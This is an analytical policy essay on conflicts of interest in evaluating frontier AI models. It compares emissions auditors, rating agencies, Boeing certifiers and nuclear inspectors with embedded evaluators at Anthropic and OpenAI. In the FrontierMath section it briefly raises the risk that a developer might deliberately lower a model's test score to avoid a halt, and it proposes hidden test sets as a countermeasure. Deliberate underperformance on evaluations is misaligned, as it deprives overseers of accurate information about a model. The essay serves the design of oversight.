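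For those plants, they assigned the auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Engineers then repeated about a fifth of the chimney readings, and the auditors did not know which ones. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus if their readings were close to the engineers'. The other plants carried on as before.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit. The new system cut the share of readings that falsely showed a plant within the limits from about 29% to about 6%. Plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish.

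Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. It is less clear which change caused the improvement, because every plant in the new system received all of them. The bonuses began a year after the other changes, but no group of plants in the new system went without them that year, so the timing is only weak evidence of their effect. A government that copied the central pool but left out the repeat checks might not get the same result.

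The repeat checks would be the hardest part to copy for AI. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions with a probe, but two teams that find no dangerous ability in a model may have made the same mistake. An AI regulator could still retest a random fifth of the models that evaluators clear, and pay evaluators a bonus when the retest confirms their findings.

### Ratings that the borrower pays for

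Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Until around 1970, the main American agencies sold their ratings to investors, but they then began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974, which created a natural experiment. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

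This is good evidence that the source of the money matters, but an issuer that pays usually also chooses the agency, so the study cannot separate the effect of payment from that of selection. Selection became more important in the 2000s, when banks packaged mortgages into complicated securities. A bank could ask several agencies how they would rate a deal, then hire the one that offered the highest rating. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them. Poor models and a nationwide fall in house prices also contributed to the downgrades, so the figure does not measure the effect of the conflict of interest.

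In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a proposal by Senator Al Franken to have a board under the SEC, rather than the banks, choose which agency gave each complex security its first rating. The final law required the SEC to study the idea and then adopt it unless it found something better. The SEC published its study in 2012 and held a public meeting in 2013, but never created the board.

The objections to Franken's plan would also apply to assigning AI evaluators. A rating agency that gets work by assignment has less reason to be better than its rivals unless the board rewards accuracy, which is hard to measure when defaults are rare. Investors might also mistake an assigned rating for a government guarantee.

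The SEC loosened the banks' control of access by requiring any bank that hired an agency for such a rating to share the same data with other agencies, so that those agencies could publish their own ratings. Few did, because nobody was paying them. An AI law that opened a developer's models to any qualified evaluator but provided no funding might also lead to few evaluations.

### Boeing's own certifiers

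The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers, but the agency has long delegated much of the checking to manufacturers' employees. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company appointed, paid and managed the engineers who did this work on the FAA's behalf, so it controlled their careers. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down.

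The engineers who represented the FAA had plenty of access. A congressional committee found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator, a delay he considered catastrophic. Several of these engineers knew about this, but none of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the engineers in this role who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

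The survey does not show that pressure caused the silence about MCAS, and the rules may not have required the engineers to pass on the simulator result. But the case is a reason not to judge an evaluator by its access alone, because employee-like access helps the public only if the evaluator can share what it learns with someone outside the company.

The committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own specialists after Boeing objected. Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve each engineer a manufacturer appoints to this work, and by penalising supervisors who interfere with those engineers. Boeing still pays its appointed engineers, so the reform mainly weakens the company's control over their selection.

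### FrontierMath

Developers have influenced AI tests through payment and access since well before the current wave of embedded evaluators. In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, of which models then solved fewer than 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. That day Epoch AI added a note to its paper disclosing that OpenAI had supported the work.

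It emerged in January 2025 that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 core problems, owned them, and could see most of the solutions. Epoch AI said its contract had stopped it from revealing the partnership until around the o3 announcement. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying or who would see their work. Epoch AI also said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems.

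There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke that promise. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, compared with OpenAI's 25%. OpenAI had used a different version of the model, more computing power and a different set of problems, which could account for the gap. The damage was that outsiders could not tell whether contamination had inflated OpenAI's score.

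Epoch AI apologised and promised to tell future contributors at the outset who was funding a project and who would have access to it. It withheld the solutions to about 50 problems from OpenAI to check whether a model did worse on problems whose answers the company had never seen. When it later added a harder set of problems, it disclosed from the start how much of the set OpenAI could access. It continued to take OpenAI's money for the benchmark. Disclosure and a hidden portion of the test were enough to make the results checkable, and a halt law could easily require both.

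OpenAI wanted a high score on FrontierMath, but a developer would want a low score if a high one could trigger a halt. The test would then have to stay hidden so that the developer couldn't deliberately lower its model's score.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Amodei proposed evaluators meant to solve the problem of access. Anthropic announced the first partnership on 18 September, with the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff will try to make models misbehave and will test the safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least 1 billion dollars in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

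Anthropic chose Accenture as an outside evaluator, will pay it directly and controls its access. Anthropic conceded in its announcement that the money should come from a pool or from government, but neither source exists yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. She also reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one contract, which gives it some protection that a small evaluator lacks. But it has built its own work around Claude, so it has little reason to want a finding that would delay the next version.

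On the same day the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, which more than 100 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Its condition that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with frontier developers would seem to rule out Accenture. The letter also deals with the levers directly:

- Evaluators should have full editorial control and the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, including private conversations with employees.
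- They should be able to go straight to the company's board.
- Developers may ask for redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect things such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- Developers should not retaliate against unflattering findings, for instance with lawsuits, and evaluators need funding that will continue after such findings.

The signatories ask each developer to admit several organisations, but do not otherwise say who should choose the evaluators. Nor do they propose giving anyone outside the company the power to prevent it from ending an evaluator's access. Read strictly, the letter's ban on rewards tied to findings might forbid the accuracy bonuses used in Gujarat, although those depended on matching a second measurement, not on whether the plant passed.

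METR's arrangement with Anthropic creates less of a financial conflict of interest, because METR's donors cover the cost. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and desks in its offices in October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR reaches its own conclusions and publishes them, but Anthropic can remove any information that is not already public. In METR's November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster.

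That may well be true, since the evidence concerned how to build better models. METR could also disclose that evidence had been redacted and describe which kinds were missing. Readers still have to take METR's word for its conclusions, which makes its independence matter more. A halt panel should not have to. The law could let evaluators give the panel everything and redact only the public version.

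Despite these limits, METR has contradicted a company that gives it access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. If a law had required a halt at that threshold, a developer would have had a strong incentive to avoid such a finding. The review appeared 16 weeks after 15 July, by which time a lab may be training a stronger model.

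METR has been frank about what it gives up for access. For its study of four companies' internal models in early 2026, it let any company withdraw before approving the use of its private information. A company that disliked the study's direction could have left without the public ever knowing it took part. METR explained in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good working relationships had affected both that choice and smaller judgments. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It stands by its conclusions, and none of the companies had the right to approve the final report.

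An evaluator does good work by omitting weak and irrelevant claims, but METR had a reason to find unflattering claims weak, and even METR would find it hard to tell how much that reason affected its judgment. A regulator deciding which model to examine first would also want a comparison between companies.

OpenAI's programme came later and is narrower. In September, Sam Altman promised that outside evaluators would get employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each covering its own subject. Critics told NPR that this fell far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff message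 each other. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The company has some reason to be careful, since outsiders with unrestricted access to its messages would see customers' data and trade secrets. But an employee who wants to say that a test was rushed will probably keep quiet if the company has to know about the conversation first.

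Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describes other terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so.

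The right to state publicly that a developer blocked a finding gives the developer a reason not to block it. This works only if readers care, and a company facing a halt might accept some embarrassment to keep the evidence out.

Mowshowitz is pleased with the choice of partners but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The prospect of being bought by a developer gives an evaluator a far stronger reason to please that developer than any fee could, though Goodfire's refusal suggests that its owners were not eager to sell.

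No law obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to keep these evaluators. A developer could decline to renew an agreement without giving a reason, or quietly answer fewer questions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access and resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

### Inspectors who cannot be sent home

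Bak-Coleman notes that embedded evaluation draws openly on nuclear safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and each operating site normally has at least two. Federal rules require the plant's owner to give them free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, and forbid the owner from warning staff that an inspector is coming.

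The industry pays for most of this through compulsory fees, but paying gives a plant little influence because it cannot choose its inspectors, send them away or withhold the fee. The table compares who controls selection, payment and access in this and other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who controls access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditors, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant, within the regulator's rules |
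| Gujarat auditors, new system | A random draw | A central pool | The regulator |
| Ratings of mortgage securities | The issuer | The issuer | Mostly the issuer |
| Boeing's certifiers | Boeing, now with FAA approval | Boeing | Boeing |
| Nuclear resident inspectors | The NRC | Plants, through compulsory fees | Federal rules |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | METR's donors | Anthropic |

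Bank supervision shows what happens when companies must pay fees but can choose which regulator they pay. Before 2011, an American lender could change its main regulator by changing its type of charter. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the lenders it oversaw, and Washington Mutual alone supplied 12 to 15% of its revenue. A Senate investigation found that the office had identified serious problems at Washington Mutual for years and done little about them. The lender collapsed in 2008, the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress abolished the office. A halt law that let developers choose between a federal tester and several state ones would recreate this problem.

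A regulator may hesitate to act against a company even when the company cannot choose it, control its funding or limit its access. In late 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks. The owner objected, and the NRC let the reactor run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner money had influenced the delay, and that the agency seemed to want absolute proof of a problem before it would close a plant.

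People who work beside a company's staff for years may also come to share their views. The NRC therefore limits an inspector to about seven years at one site, and the main regulator of national banks rotates the lead examiners at the largest banks roughly every five years. These limits may be far too long. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. One employee told him capture had set in within three weeks.

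Studies of inspectors in other fields suggest that familiarity softens judgment. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factory working conditions and found that auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before or when the factory was paying for the audit. In *A Tale of Repetition* (2018), Jin and Lee found that inspectors new to a Florida restaurant reported 12.7 to 17.5% more violations than inspectors on their second visit. Part of the difference arose because some inspectors were stricter than others, and part because the inspector was new to the restaurant.

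A frontier lab is much harder to understand than a restaurant kitchen, so an AI evaluator who left after a year would lose more understanding than a restaurant inspector would. Rotation is also awkward with so few companies. Someone who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI carries secrets that are valuable to a rival, and either company could reasonably object. It would be easier to keep a small resident team, replace one or two of its members each year, and bring in someone new for a few weeks before any capability determination. Apollo's four months at OpenAI leave little time for friendships to form, but may also be too short for evaluators to learn where the problems are.

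### Assigning evaluators by law

Anthropic has proposed taking some control over outside evaluators away from developers, including itself. Its June 2026 policy essay called for mandatory tests of the most powerful models by a qualified third party, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The tests could be run by a government agency or by private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The legislative proposal released with the essay would require evaluators to have no financial ties to the developer. It would also require evaluators to be rated and assigned to developers, to prevent "evaluator shopping".

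This resembles Franken's plan for rating agencies, and it would have ruled out the deal Anthropic made with Accenture three months later. Anthropic can fairly answer that it had to start with some arrangement while no assignment system existed. Amodei's second essay on pacing, in November, again called for the law to require both outside auditing and embedded evaluators.

Rating the evaluators would be difficult for the same reason Franken's critics gave, which is that catastrophes are too rare to show who was right. A regulator could instead give evaluators a model with a known hidden ability and see who finds it, or count how often a later team discovers something an evaluator missed. Such a score would reward thoroughness and would not depend on whether the developer liked the report.

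If an agency assigns evaluators by judgment, a White House that wanted to protect one lab and punish another could send a lenient evaluator to the first and a harsh one to the second. A random draw would prevent this, but it would have to exclude anyone with a stake in the developer or its rivals, and in a field this small that might sometimes leave only one or two names. Drawing two evaluators for each model and giving the panel both reports would help when one evaluator was weak. In the earlier example, the chance that both miss the danger is 9%, compared with 30% for one. Two evaluators would also raise more false alarms, so the panel would need time to find out why they disagreed.

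Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pool their money in a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an association of those developers, would help to start. Pooling stops a single company from punishing an evaluator by withholding payment. It protects evaluators less when all the companies dislike a finding, such as a ruling that current methods can automate AI research, which might threaten every one of them. If the companies ran the fund together, they could then shrink it without having to explain why.

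A compulsory levy would avoid this if the law fixed the rate and an independent body spent the money. A rate of 0.1% of revenue would raise about 68 million dollars a year from Anthropic alone, based on its third-quarter figures, nearly seven times what the US testing centre receives. The same law could copy the nuclear rule on access almost word for word. Evaluators could then stay until the regulator withdrew them, and a developer that locked them out would be breaking the law instead of ending a partnership.
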